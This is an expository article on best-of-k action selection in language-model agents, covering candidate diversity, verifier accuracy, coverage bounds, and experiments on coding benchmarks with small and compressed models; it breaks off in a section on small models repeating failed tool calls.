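# Candidate diversity as a limit on agents that sample and select their actions

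## How an agent samples and selects its actions

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking on a web page, and reading the results. A program around the model, called the harness, builds the model's prompt, executes its actions and records the results. Language models produce text partly at random, so the same model in the same situation may propose a good command one time and a bad one the next. A bad command can also make every later step harder, for example by installing the wrong package.

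Some agents sample several candidate actions before each step and run only one. A model called the generator proposes the candidates, and the agent runs the one ranked highest by a verifier, which can be another model, a trained scoring function or a test. Researchers call this method best-of-k, where k is the number of candidates. The agent can do no better than its best candidate. If the candidates are copies of one another, or all rest on the same mistake, drawing more of them uses more compute but improves the result little. It is still unclear how much a lack of diverse candidates limits weaker agents and how much a poor verifier does, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results.

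### One step at a command line

*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma et al., 2026) gives a real example. A terminal agent with a 27-billion-parameter model was repairing a web application, under instructions not to touch the test files. At step 28, one of the three test suites was still failing because TypeScript, the application's language, rejected an import with error code 6137.

At each step, the generator receives the history, which consists of the task, every command executed so far, and the terminal's output after each. It writes eight possible next commands, each drawn separately, which form the candidate set. The harness parses the candidates, drops any without a well-formed tool call, and merges those with identical tool names and arguments. If only one candidate remains, the harness runs it without a comparison.

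At step 28, the eight candidates differed enough for the choice between them to matter. One wrote a new configuration file but never connected it to the test runner. Another edited the right file but used an option that filters file paths and has no effect on error codes. Only one of the eight made the repair directly, by configuring the test runner to ignore error 6137.

The same 27-billion-parameter model also served as the verifier, an arrangement known as self-verification. It saw the task, the history and the candidate commands, but not the reasoning the generator had written before each command. It compared candidates two at a time and chose the working repair, though its reason was partly wrong. It rejected the rival command on the grounds that its option did not exist, but the option exists and does something else. The harness executed the chosen command, and all the tests passed.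 The harness then added the command and its output to the history and discarded the other seven candidates, and the model generated the next eight from the new history. Kang and colleagues picked this step to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show how often selection succeeds.

All of this is step-level selection, a choice among next actions before any of them runs. In trajectory-level selection, the agent works through the whole task several times and the verifier chooses among the complete attempts. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) compares the two with k = 3 and the same verifier model. At step level, the verifier compares three next actions, and only the selected one enters the history. At trajectory level, it compares three final answers on search tasks, or three finished patches on some of the programming tasks.

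Trajectory-level and step-level selection have different drawbacks. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* that trajectory-level selection comes too late to change any action inside an attempt. It also needs a separate environment for every attempt, which is awkward when the environment is somebody's own computer. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) note in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* that step-level candidates inherit the same past, including any wrong turns, while separate attempts can reach a patch through different files. Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the share of tasks that a single attempt solves, and pass@k, the share that at least one of k attempts solves.

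### The executed action is always one of the candidates

By definition, best-of-k returns one of the candidates that the generator sampled. The verifier can therefore change how often each of the generator's actions is chosen, but it cannot produce a command that the generator did not generate.

The agent can execute a command only if it appears among the k draws. If the generator proposes the command with probability p, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is at most kp, so selection can make a command at most k times more likely. A command that the generator writes once in a thousand tries will run on at most 0.8% of steps when k is 8, even with a perfect verifier. *Best-of-Q* (2026), which ranks three candidate actions with a learned value function, explicitly assumes that at least one of the three is optimal or close to it.

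Drawing more candidates does not help by itself, either. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot policies, includes a control that picks at random between two independent draws. The chosen action has the same distribution as a single draw, so any improvement over this control must come from the verifier. Kang and colleagues ran a similar control on terminal tasks. Their agent drew eight commands and executed the first one that parsed. It succeeded in 49.66% of runs, against 50.00% for the ordinary agent that draws one command, a difference of one run in 294.

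Best-of-k needs both coverage, the probability that the candidate set contains at least one useful candidate, and identifiability, which means that the verifier has enough evidence to tell the useful candidate from the rest. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that coverage does not guarantee identifiability. Oracle selection is a hypothetical perfect choice that finds a useful candidate whenever there is one, so its success rate equals the coverage. It fails only when the generator has produced no useful candidate, and any additional failures under a real verifier are due to the verifier.

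### Two problems that share the name repetition

Papers on agents use "repetition" both for copies within one candidate set and for an action that the agent tries again at later steps. Either can occur without the other. If four candidates are all copies of a command that the agent has never run, the verifier has nothing to choose between. If they are four different commands that have all failed before, the verifier can choose between them, but none of them is a good option.

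*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studies repetition across steps in small models that tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Chen and colleagues measured repetition both across steps and within a step, and the two results were very different. Their agents run on mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks. They compared actions by which sub-networks were active, so two differently worded commands can count as similar. They then sorted 1,021 attempts by how closely each attempt's actions resembled its own recent actions. In the fifth with the least resemblance, 33.8% of attempts solved their task, compared with 5.4% in the fifth with the most.

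Among the candidates at a single step, resemblance to the history predicted success about as well as chance, so there isn't a strong case for always choosing the most novel one. An attempt that keeps repeating itself is probably failing, but it may be repeating itself because the task is too hard, in which case a newer-looking command would not help.

### Commands that cannot run and commands that do the same thing

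A candidate also has to be executable. Capable models usually produce a readable tool call. Of the 130,464 candidates that Chen and colleagues checked, 99.8% contained one. Actions on web pages can fail in more ways. The harness in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) also checks that the arguments have the right form and that the target button or field exists on the page, and it allows up to five retries when a check fails.

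A command can pass every such check and still be useless. In one case from Kang and colleagues, the task called for a server listening on port 9090. One candidate began by killing every process whose command line contained "9090". Its own command line also contained "9090", so it could easily have killed itself before starting the server.

The opposite problem is near-duplicates, which are candidates that look different but have the same effect. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021), on a contest to translate English into shell commands, gives the example of `tree`, `ls -R` and `find`, each of which can list all the files under a folder. No general procedure can decide whether two shell commands are equivalent, so an agent's software has to approximate. *Agent Alpha* (2026), on agents that operate a graphical desktop, treats two clicks a couple of pixels apart as the same action and rejects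 the duplicate.

The usual way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. But temperature acts on words, and *DORA Explorer* (2026) explains that a high setting may change the phrasing without changing the parsed action, or may produce invalid output. *LiTS* (2026) measured this on crossword puzzles. The software raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 whenever it detected a duplicate, yet 81.1% of the output from 127 model calls was still duplicated. The search failed even when the program scored candidates against the true answers, which is strong evidence of a candidate limit, though it comes from a single puzzle environment.

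The number of duplicates a study finds depends on its method of detecting them. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, applied two filters when they built training data for a verifier. They dropped a candidate if the distinct tokens it shared with one they had already kept made up at least 80% of all the distinct tokens in the two. Then they executed the remaining candidates and dropped those that produced the same non-empty output. The token filter would treat `tree` and `find` as different commands, and so would the output filter, because the two print their lists in different formats. A running agent also cannot use the output filter without first executing the candidates, which step-level selection is meant to avoid.

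Near-duplicates do extra harm when the agent selects by majority vote, because they split the vote for a good action. Lee and colleagues found that on one set of web tasks, success fell from 83.3% with one candidate to 80.1% with 32. They then had a language model merge answers such as "N/A" and "Not found" before counting. With eight candidates, merging raised success from 83.3% to 84.5%. But with 16, the merged vote reached only 82.1%, which is lower than with one candidate, so split votes cannot fully explain the decline.

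### How many different actions k draws contain

If the k draws are independent, the expected number of different actions among them has a short formula. Let p_a be the probability that the generator proposes action a. Then

expected number of distinct actions = Σ_a [1 − (1 − p_a)^k].

Action a is missing from all k draws with probability (1 − p_a)^k, so it appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_a)^k. Adding these probabilities over all actions gives the expected number of distinct actions. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves this formula for single tokens, the word fragments that models write, and shows that the expected number falls towards 1 as the probability of one option approaches 1. The formula also holds for whole actions if p_a is the total probability of all wordings with the same effect.

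Two hypothetical agents each sample four candidate actions. The narrow agent has three possible actions, with probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The broad agent has four possible actions, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Narrow agent | Broad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected distinct actions in 4 draws | 1.53 | 2.56 |
| Chance that all 4 draws are the same action | 52% | 4% |
| Useful action is the agent's second choice: one draw | 10% | 30% |
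| Useful action is the agent's second choice: coverage with 4 draws | 34% | 76% |
| Useful action is the agent's first choice: one draw | 85% | 40% |
| Useful action is the agent's first choice: coverage with 4 draws | 99.9% | 87% |

On about half of its steps, the narrow agent draws the same action all four times, so the verifier has no alternatives to choose from. When the useful action is the agent's second choice, even oracle selection fails on two steps out of three because that action is not among the draws. Doubling the draws to eight raises coverage to 57%, which is still below the broad agent's coverage with four.

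But coverage depends only on the total probability that the generator gives to useful actions, so spreading probability over more actions helps only if some of it goes to useful ones. When the useful action is each agent's first choice, the narrow agent has better coverage, although the expected number of distinct actions is the same as before. It hardly needs a verifier, since a single draw is right 85% of the time. Four different commands based on the same wrong diagnosis count as four distinct actions but provide no coverage. Lee and colleagues saw more disagreement among candidates in failed web tasks than in successful ones, perhaps because hard steps lead to more varied proposals.

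### What "weaker" can mean

Weaker agents might be expected to sample less varied actions, but "weaker" can mean several things: a model may be smaller, less trained, compressed after training (for instance by storing its numbers at lower precision), or lower-scoring on a benchmark. Studies differ in which of these they test. Gumaan worked with models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues compared models of 4, 9 and 27 billion. Bhandari and colleagues used two generators that score about 47% and 73% on the same terminal benchmark.

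More training can reduce variety. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that further training on board games narrowed the range of moves an 8-billion-parameter model made, and that raising the temperature afterwards did little to widen it. Across studies, larger models do not always score higher. The lower-scoring generator of Bhandari and colleagues has 35 billion parameters, more than the largest of the three that Kang and colleagues compared.

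## Small and compressed models on coding tasks: the ceiling on selection

On coding benchmarks, researchers can tell coverage failures from verifier failures by running the hidden tests on every candidate afterwards, including those the agent discarded. Two groups did this in 2026. In *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models* (now titled *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*), Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of both kinds of failure and measured them on software repairs by a small OpenAI model. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) asked how much of a large model's coding ability a smaller or compressed model can recover by making several attempts.

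In most of these experiments, the weaker models came close to the coverage of the stronger ones with enough samples. But their correct programs were rarer, and the verifier often missed them.

### Coverage does not imply identifiability

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. An agent has M actions, exactly one of which is bad, and a hidden number θ determines which. The generator chooses among all M actions with equal probability, whatever θ is. With M = 100, a single draw is useful 99% of the time, so coverage is almost perfect. But the draws follow the same distribution for every θ, so sampling more of them gives no information about which action to avoid.

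The verifier has two parts. A critic examines one candidate and either rejects it or lets it through, and it must never reject a useful one. A comparator examines two candidates and picks the better one. Neither can work here, because the evidence is the same whatever the value of θ. Action 7 is useful whenever θ is not 7, so the critic must let it through in those cases, which means it also lets it through when θ is 7 and the action is bad. The comparator should pick action 8 over action 7 more than half the time if θ is 7, and action 7 over action 8 more than half the time if θ is 8. It cannot do both with the same evidence.

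This verifier has no information about the hidden number, while real verifiers usually have much more information about their task. A model that judges software patches is given the bug report and was trained on a great deal of code. The result shows only that drawing more samples is not enough to create a verifier. The extra information has to come from another source, such as running a test or checking a program's types.

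Majority voting selects the most frequent answer among the draws, without other information about whether it is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that as the number of draws grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so accuracy approaches the share of tasks on which that answer is right. On the other tasks, more draws make a wrong answer more likely to win.

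### A bound on the error at one step

Sunkaraneni and colleagues analyse an agent that takes several steps to solve a task. An action is useful if a correct solution is still reachable after it and less work remains than before. At each step the generator draws k candidates, and critics judge each one m times. The harness drops any candidate that a critic rejects even once. Comparators then vote r times on every remaining pair, and the harness executes the candidate that wins the most pairs. The probability of ending up without a useful action is at most

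(1 − α)^k + k² · exp(−βm − 2rσ²).

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is a lower limit on the probability that a single draw is useful.
- k is the number of candidates.
- β is a lower limit on the probability that one critic call rejects a bad candidate.
- m is the number of critic calls per candidate.
- σ is the comparator's edge over a coin flip. It prefers a useful candidate to a bad one with probability at least 1/2 + σ.
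- r is the number of comparator votes on each pair, which must be odd.

The first term covers the case in which all k independent draws fail to produce a useful candidate. The second covers the case in which a bad candidate beats a useful one. A bad candidate passes all m critic calls with probability at most (1 − β)^m, and so at most exp(−βm). It must then win or tie the majority vote against a useful candidate. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent votes strays far from its expected value, shows that this happens with probability at most exp(−2rσ²). The factor k² appears because there are at most k² pairs of a useful and a bad candidate.

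Drawing more candidates therefore shrinks the first term and increases the second. With α = 0.3, the first term falls from 70% for one draw to 5.8% for eight. But drawing eight candidates also raises the factor k² from 1 to 64, and whether the verifier can offset that depends on β and σ.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured the critic's rejection rate and the comparator's edge for several verifiers. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, the critic rejected 69% of wrong solutions and the comparator's edge was 0.40. With five critic calls and five votes per pair, the second term is about 4% using the sharper factor (1 − β)^m. On software patches, a critic using the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B rejected only 4% of wrong patches, and the better of two comparators had an edge of 0.09. The same calculation gives 48 for these values, which is no limit at all because a probability cannot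 exceed 1.

The bound's assumptions also favor the verifier. It assumes that critics never reject a correct candidate, but both critics rejected about 6% of them. A version of the bound that allows for this adds m times the false-rejection rate, or 30 percentage points at five calls. The formula also treats repeated votes on the same pair as independent. On one fixed set of patches, the share of tasks solved was 75.48% with one vote per pair, 76.16% with three and 75.89% with fifteen. Going from three votes to fifteen raised the cost per task from $1.10 to $1.85 without increasing the share of tasks solved. The comparator probably misjudges the same pairs in the same way each time, so a verifier can make errors that more calls do not correct.

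The bound therefore gives no usable error rate for software patches. It is still a good way to categorize failures, though its first term also rests on an assumption that often fails.

### Two agents with the same pass@1

The expression (1 − α)^k is small for large k only if each draw has a decent chance of success on every task. An average success rate doesn't show whether this is true. Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 50%. One, the even agent, succeeds on half of its attempts at every task. The other, the split agent, always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest.

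With eight attempts and oracle selection, the even agent fails a task only when all eight attempts fail. That happens on one task in 256, so it solves 99.6% of them. The split agent still solves 50%, and no verifier can raise that figure, because its attempts at each task either all succeed or all fail.

For any agent, let q be its probability of solving a given task in one attempt. Its coverage is

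1 − E[(1 − q)^k],

where E is the average over tasks. As k grows, coverage approaches the share of tasks for which q is above zero. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call the remaining share the blind-spot floor. They prove the same for a single step and for anything else that all k draws have in common, which could include a misleading line in the shared prompt. The probability that every draw misses is then B + R_k. B is the floor, and R_k is a remainder that more draws can shrink towards zero.

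The table adds a third agent, whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. Its average is also 50%, and its coverage is k/(k + 1).

| Number of draws | Even agent | Spread agent | Split agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 66.7% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 88.9% | 50% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 98.0% | 50% |

Bay and Yearick prove that an agent with a pass@1 of s can never have coverage above 1 − (1 − s)^k, which the even agent reaches. For k of 2 or more, coverage falls below that value whenever the success rate differs between tasks. This is because (1 − q)^k, the chance that k draws all fail on a task with success rate q, is a convex function of q, so making some tasks harder loses more coverage than making others easier by the same amount gains. One more draw halves the number of tasks the even agent misses, whereas the spread agent has to roughly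 double its draws to do the same.

The split agent could have a high expected number of distinct actions and still have no coverage on the tasks it cannot solve. Mixing several generators raises the ceiling only if some can solve tasks that the others cannot.

Nobody can observe directly that q is zero. If a generator has a 2% chance of solving a task on each draw, eight draws will all fail 85% of the time, and the results will then look the same as for a task it can never solve. The difference matters because more draws would eventually solve the first kind of task, while the second needs a different model, prompt or set of tools.

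### GPT-5.4 nano on software repairs

Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran their main experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and its patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the agent never sees. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, independently produced eight patches for each task. The researchers tried different verifiers on the same saved patches, so any difference in score came from selection alone.

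GPT-5.4 nano also served as the verifier. In the best version, five critic calls judged each patch, and the harness dropped any patch that received no positive votes. The comparator then judged the remaining patches in pairs. For each pair, it had to state a hypothesis about the fault and check both patches against it before choosing one. The harness presented every pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same patch won both times, because these judgements can depend on which patch comes first.

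A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks. Coverage with eight attempts was 79.0%, and the verifier's choices solved 76.4%, which matches a single attempt by the stronger models Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking. The share of the available gain that selection recovered is

(76.4 − 67.0) / (79.0 − 67.0) = 78.3%.

However, the 67.0% comes from a separate run. The eight saved patches were correct 68.4% of the time on average, and using that as the baseline gives a recovered share of about 75%.

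Most of the work was done by comparing patches in pairs.

Without any critics, the comparator's choices solved 75.8% of the 500 tasks, and the lenient critic filter added three more. A strict filter, which kept only patches that all five critic calls approved, led to two fewer solved tasks than the lenient filter because it discarded correct patches.

After selection, 118 tasks remained unsolved. On 105 of them (89%), none of the eight patches passed the hidden tests. On the other 13 (11%), at least one patch passed, but the verifier selected one that failed. A perfect verifier could therefore add only 2.6 percentage points. Doubling the number of patches to 16 raised coverage to just 79.2%, a gain of one task.

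Bay and Yearick reach the opposite conclusion, that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer rather than generating one. Their argument concerns systems that have no reliable check and choose by vote or learned score. GPT-5.4 nano's comparator could reason about each patch's effect on the code, and once it had recovered most of the available gain, most of the remaining shortfall came from missing candidates.

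Some of those 105 tasks may look like blind spots only because their tests reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If many of these are among the 105, the model may have written correct patches that the tests rejected, and its real coverage would be higher than 79.0%.

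### Weaker generators with similar coverage

GPT-5.4 nano was a favourable case for the verifier. Sunkaraneni and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other generators, using a simpler verifier with no critics and three comparator votes per pair. The last column of the table gives the share of unsolved tasks for which a passing patch was available.

| Generator | One attempt | After selection | Coverage, k = 8 | Gain recovered | Failures with a passing patch available |
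|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% | 29% |

The generators differ by 14.6 points on a single attempt but by only 4.4 points in coverage. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solves far fewer tasks than GPT-5.4 nano on one attempt, but its eight patches include a correct one almost as often. Selection errors account for a larger share of failures in the two weaker generators. Most failures in every row are still tasks with no passing patch, so better selection alone could not bring any of these agents much above 79%.

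Selection depends heavily on the information available to the verifier. In a separate comparison on the Qwen3.6-27B patches, a comparator given only the problem description and the two patches recovered 24% of the available gain. With access to the project's code as well, it recovered 40% from the same candidates. Its accuracy on pairs where it reached a decision rose from 56% to 63%, which is still weak. Even so, this comparison is the cleanest evidence in the paper that the verifier's information can limit an agent independently of its candidates.

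How a verifier scores candidates also matters. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator's coverage rose from 49.1% with one draw to 83.6% with eight. A slightly larger model that compared the answers in pairs recovered 77% to 80% of the gain at two, four and eight draws. Critics that scored one answer at a time did much worse as the number of draws grew. Their top score was tied on 55.6% of problems with two answers and on 92.6% with eight, so they usually could not identify a single best answer.

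Selection sometimes gave worse results than keeping the first candidate. On CommonGen, where the task is to write a sentence using a given set of words, the comparator tended to pick sentences that left some of the words out, and success fell from 80.5% for the first candidate to 73.0% after selection. On the Gemma-4-31B patches, taking the shortest patch solved 62.8% of tasks, more than the comparator's 61.0%. The same rule did much worse on the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B patches, where it solved 29.4%, little more than half of what a random pick would.

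In other cases an ordinary program can do the model's job with less computation. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and a simple program can check whether a plan works. The first plan was correct 59.5% of the time. With five plans, the model-based verifier and the checking program both raised this to 99.0%, but with the program, the models processed and generated only about a sixth as much text. On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, running the public example tests also matched the full verifier, at 75.2%.

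### Fewer parameters and lower precision

The four generators above come from different families and differ in more than strength. Galanti and colleagues made more controlled comparisons by varying one property at a time. To vary size, they used Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, mainly the versions with 3 to 32 billion parameters. To vary precision, they compressed some of these models from 16 bits per parameter to 8 or 4. They also compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B, which takes up 54.7 gigabytes, with a one-bit version that takes up 3.8.

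Each model wrote 50 programs per task. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tasks require short Python functions, BigCodeBench tasks require programs that combine many library functions, and LiveCodeBench tasks are programming-contest problems.

| Benchmark | One attempt, 3B | One attempt, 32B | Coverage with 50, 3B | Coverage with 50, 7B | Coverage with 50, 14B | Coverage with 50, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
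| HumanEval+ | 77.4% | 85.1% | 93.9% | 92.7% | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| MBPP+ | 61.6% | 77.9% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 41.3% | 56.6% | 75.6% | 76.9% | 77.0% | 75.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.5% | 27.1% | 30.3% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 42.9% |

On three of the four benchmarks, a model with a tenth of the parameters is less reliable on each attempt but has practically the same coverage. The exception is LiveCodeBench, where the smaller models produce no correct program for many tasks that the larger ones solve, leaving a verifier nothing correct to select.

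Compression had even less effect on coverage. The one-bit model scored 2.2 to 8.3 points lower than the original on a single attempt, but its coverage with 50 attempts stayed within 1.5 points of the original's. On BigCodeBench, single-attempt success fell from 26.7% to 19.2%, while coverage was 70.8% before compression and 72.3% after. On every benchmark, the one-bit model reached the original's single-attempt score with two to four attempts when tests were used to choose among them.

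On these tasks, being small or compressed mostly makes a model's good candidates rarer, and a competent verifier can make up for that. With eight attempts and some of the benchmark's own tests as the verifier, the 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched a single attempt by the 32-billion-parameter model on MBPP+ (77.8% against 77.9%) and beat it on the other three benchmarks.

Larger models regain their advantage when they have to write their own tests. On BigCodeBench, the 3- and 32-billion-parameter models have almost identical coverage. When they choose among 50 attempts using the benchmark's visible tests, they solve 64.7% and 69.7% of tasks. When they use tests they wrote themselves, they solve 49.7% and 62.7%. The smaller model may write worse tests, or its correct programs may be too rare among the 50 to stand out. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

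One of the failures on LiveCodeBench was mainly a formatting problem. The evaluation software expected each program inside a marked code block, and only about a quarter of the output from Qwen3.6-27B and its compressed versions had one. Output without the block never passed. For 93 of the 175 tasks, the uncompressed model did not produce a single correctly formatted program in 50 attempts. Its coverage was 34.3%, which leaves 115 tasks without a passing program, so formatting alone accounts for about four fifths of the tasks it appeared unable to solve. The one-bit version had 78 tasks with no correctly formatted program. A shared formatting problem like this affects every draw, and changing the prompt or the software that extracts the program might fix it more easily than switching to a larger model.

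### Three kinds of failure among 500 programs

Galanti and colleagues looked more closely at self-verification by drawing up to 500 programs per task from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The model wrote tests from the task description. A method called CodeT then ran every program on every test, grouped programs that behaved alike, and favoured large groups that passed many tests. Separate hidden tests determined whether the chosen program was correct.

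The researchers divided the failures into three kinds, based on what an ideal selector could have done with the same test results. In the first, none of the 500 programs was correct. In the second, a correct program and a wrong one had the same results, such as passing the first three tests and failing the fourth, so no rule that uses only these results could tell them apart. In the third, their results differed, so an ideal rule could have chosen the correct program, but the rule being tested used the results poorly.

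| Benchmark | Solved | Poor use of test results | Tests cannot separate programs | No correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |

Most failures on LiveCodeBench come from a lack of correct candidates. The model never wrote a correct program for 57% of the tasks, and these tasks make up more than three quarters of the failures. Some of them might still be solved with more draws. The model wrote at least one correct program for 37.1% of tasks with 50 draws and for 42.9% with 500, which matches the 32-billion-parameter model with 50. Some tasks that seemed out of reach at 50 draws were therefore only unlikely to be solved, although ten times as many programs is a large increase for a gain of about six percentage points.

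On BigCodeBench, verifier problems (weak tests and poor use of their results) cause 25.6% of tasks to fail, compared with 19.7% that fail because there is no correct program to select. Galanti and colleagues describe this benchmark as limited mainly by its tests. That is slightly too strong, since weak tests alone cause about as many failures as the lack of a correct program.

Better tests do help there. In the experiment with 50 draws, a 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5% of BigCodeBench tasks with tests it wrote itself and 67.9% with the benchmark's visible tests. Its coverage was 76.4%, so the better tests closed more than half of the gap. Like the project code that Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave their comparator, they improved selection among existing candidates.

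Having a larger model write the tests was much less effective. With the 500 programs held fixed, tests from the 32-billion-parameter model changed the result by 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 points on HumanEval+. The larger model's tests apparently missed much of the same behaviour as the smaller one's. The researchers could not repeat this on LiveCodeBench because they had not kept the programs, and they report no comparison for BigCodeBench, where it would have been most informative.

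Longer reasoning may make correct programs easier to pick out. Qwen3-30B-A3B comes in a version that reasons at length before it answers and one that does not. With 50 attempts on LiveCodeBench and public tests as the verifier, the reasoning version solved 64.6% of tasks and the other 52.6%. Their coverage was much closer, at roughly 68% and 65%, so most of the improvement came from the public tests identifying correct programs more reliably.

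### From finished programs to single actions

Both experiments use trajectory-level selection, so the verifier sees finished patches or programs, which are the easiest outputs to test. The theory of Sunkaraneni and colleagues also covers selection among next actions, and it suggests that next actions are harder to verify.

They prove that a reliable check on finished solutions need not provide an efficient check on single steps. Their example is the task of finding switch settings that turn on a logic circuit's output. Anyone can check a complete setting by running the circuit. A single step sets one more switch, and it is a good step only if some setting of the remaining switches still works. Deciding that is NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and many bad commands are easy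 to recognise. But a repair agent has a similar problem halfway through its work, when the tests will fail after the next command whether or not the command was good.

Errors also accumulate across steps. The upper bound on a task's failure rate is the bound for one step multiplied by the number of steps, so a 2% chance of a bad choice at each of 30 steps allows a failure rate of up to 60%.

Neither study measures duplicate actions within a run. Galanti and colleagues had their models write each program in a single reply, so there were no intermediate actions to compare. GPT-5.4 nano took many actions to produce each patch, but Sunkaraneni and colleagues scored only the patches. On the 105 tasks without a passing patch, the scores would be the same whether the model kept proposing the same useless command or tried many different commands based on a wrong diagnosis.

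## Small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail

When a tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the history and ask the model for its next action. Gumaan tested six small instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that every model gave the failed call a higher probability once it was in the history, although the error message should have made a repeat less likely. A model like this, used to generate candidate actions, would fill part of the candidate set with a call that has already failed.

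But a program had written those failing calls, not the models. When one of the models chose its own calls, it repeated failed calls less often when it had a record of them.

### Corrective gain

Gumaan defines the corrective gain G of a failure record as

G = log P(failed call | history before the attempt) − log P(failed call | history with the call and its error message).

The gain is positive if the record makes the model less likely to write the same call again, and negative if the record makes a repeat more likely. The logarithms are natural, so the gain is in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7.

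The record adds two things to the history at once: the text of the call, and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also scored the call after a neutral record, which contains the call and a bare acknowledgement that it was received. This splits the effect into two terms:

- copying term = log P(failed call | neutral record) − log P(failed call | before)
- meaning term = log P(failed call | failure record) − log P(failed call | neutral record)

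The two terms add up to −G. If a model makes good use of error messages, its meaning term should be strongly negative.

The main test environment, ToolShed, is a simulated office with twelve tools for things such as files, contacts and calendar events. A program took correct calls and broke each in one way, for instance by dropping an argument or misspelling the tool's name. All the models were given calls from the same fixed pool, because larger models make rarer and harder mistakes of their own, which would have made it difficult to compare sizes fairly. Three of the six models were also tested on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, where each action is a whole function containing one bug and the error message is the Python interpreter's real output.

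### One failed call under four histories

Suppose the correct call is `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`. The program renames the argument to produce `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, which the tool rejects. Without having the model generate any text, Gumaan computes how likely it would be to write the broken call under four histories that are identical up to this step. The first contains no attempt, and the other three contain the broken call followed by its error message, the neutral acknowledgement, or an invented success message.

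The table shows the average changes for SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest of the six models, over all its ToolShed test cases.

| What the history contains | Change in the failed call's log-probability |
|---|---|
| No attempt | 0 |
| The call and a neutral acknowledgement | +11.67 nats |
| The call and a success message | +12.92 nats |
| The call and its error message | +13.91 nats |

An increase of 13.91 nats multiplies the call's probability by about a million. Such a large increase is possible because any exact string of that length starts out extremely unlikely. The model was also slightly more likely to write the call again after an error message than after a success message. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message has to name the tool and the argument again.

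### Copying outweighs the error message

Across the six models, the gain on tool calls averaged −17.38 nats. The copying term was 14.50 nats, or 83% of the effect. The gain per token was −1.03 nats, which multiplies each token's probability by 2.8. The per-token gain was about the same for the Python functions, which are much longer. Every model had a negative gain on at least 90% of the test cases.

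On the Python problems, the error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the buggy function, but the effect was far too small to offset their tendency to copy it. For SmolLM2-360M, the copying term was 71.02 nats and the meaning term was −0.67 nats.

Having the failed call in the history also made the correct call more likely, since the two share most of their text. But the correct call gained only 4.30 nats on average, so it fell 13.12 nats further behind the failed one.

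Gumaan reports two measures that are easier to interpret. For the first, the models scored four fixed calls in each test case: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The second measure is how often the models would have written the exact failed call under greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most likely next token. This rose from 0% of cases before the attempt to 19% after it.

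These averages hide large differences between the models.

| Model | Copying term | Meaning term | Failed call's share, before | Failed call's share, after | Greedy repeats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.69 | 2.23 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.08 | 2.54 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.91 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
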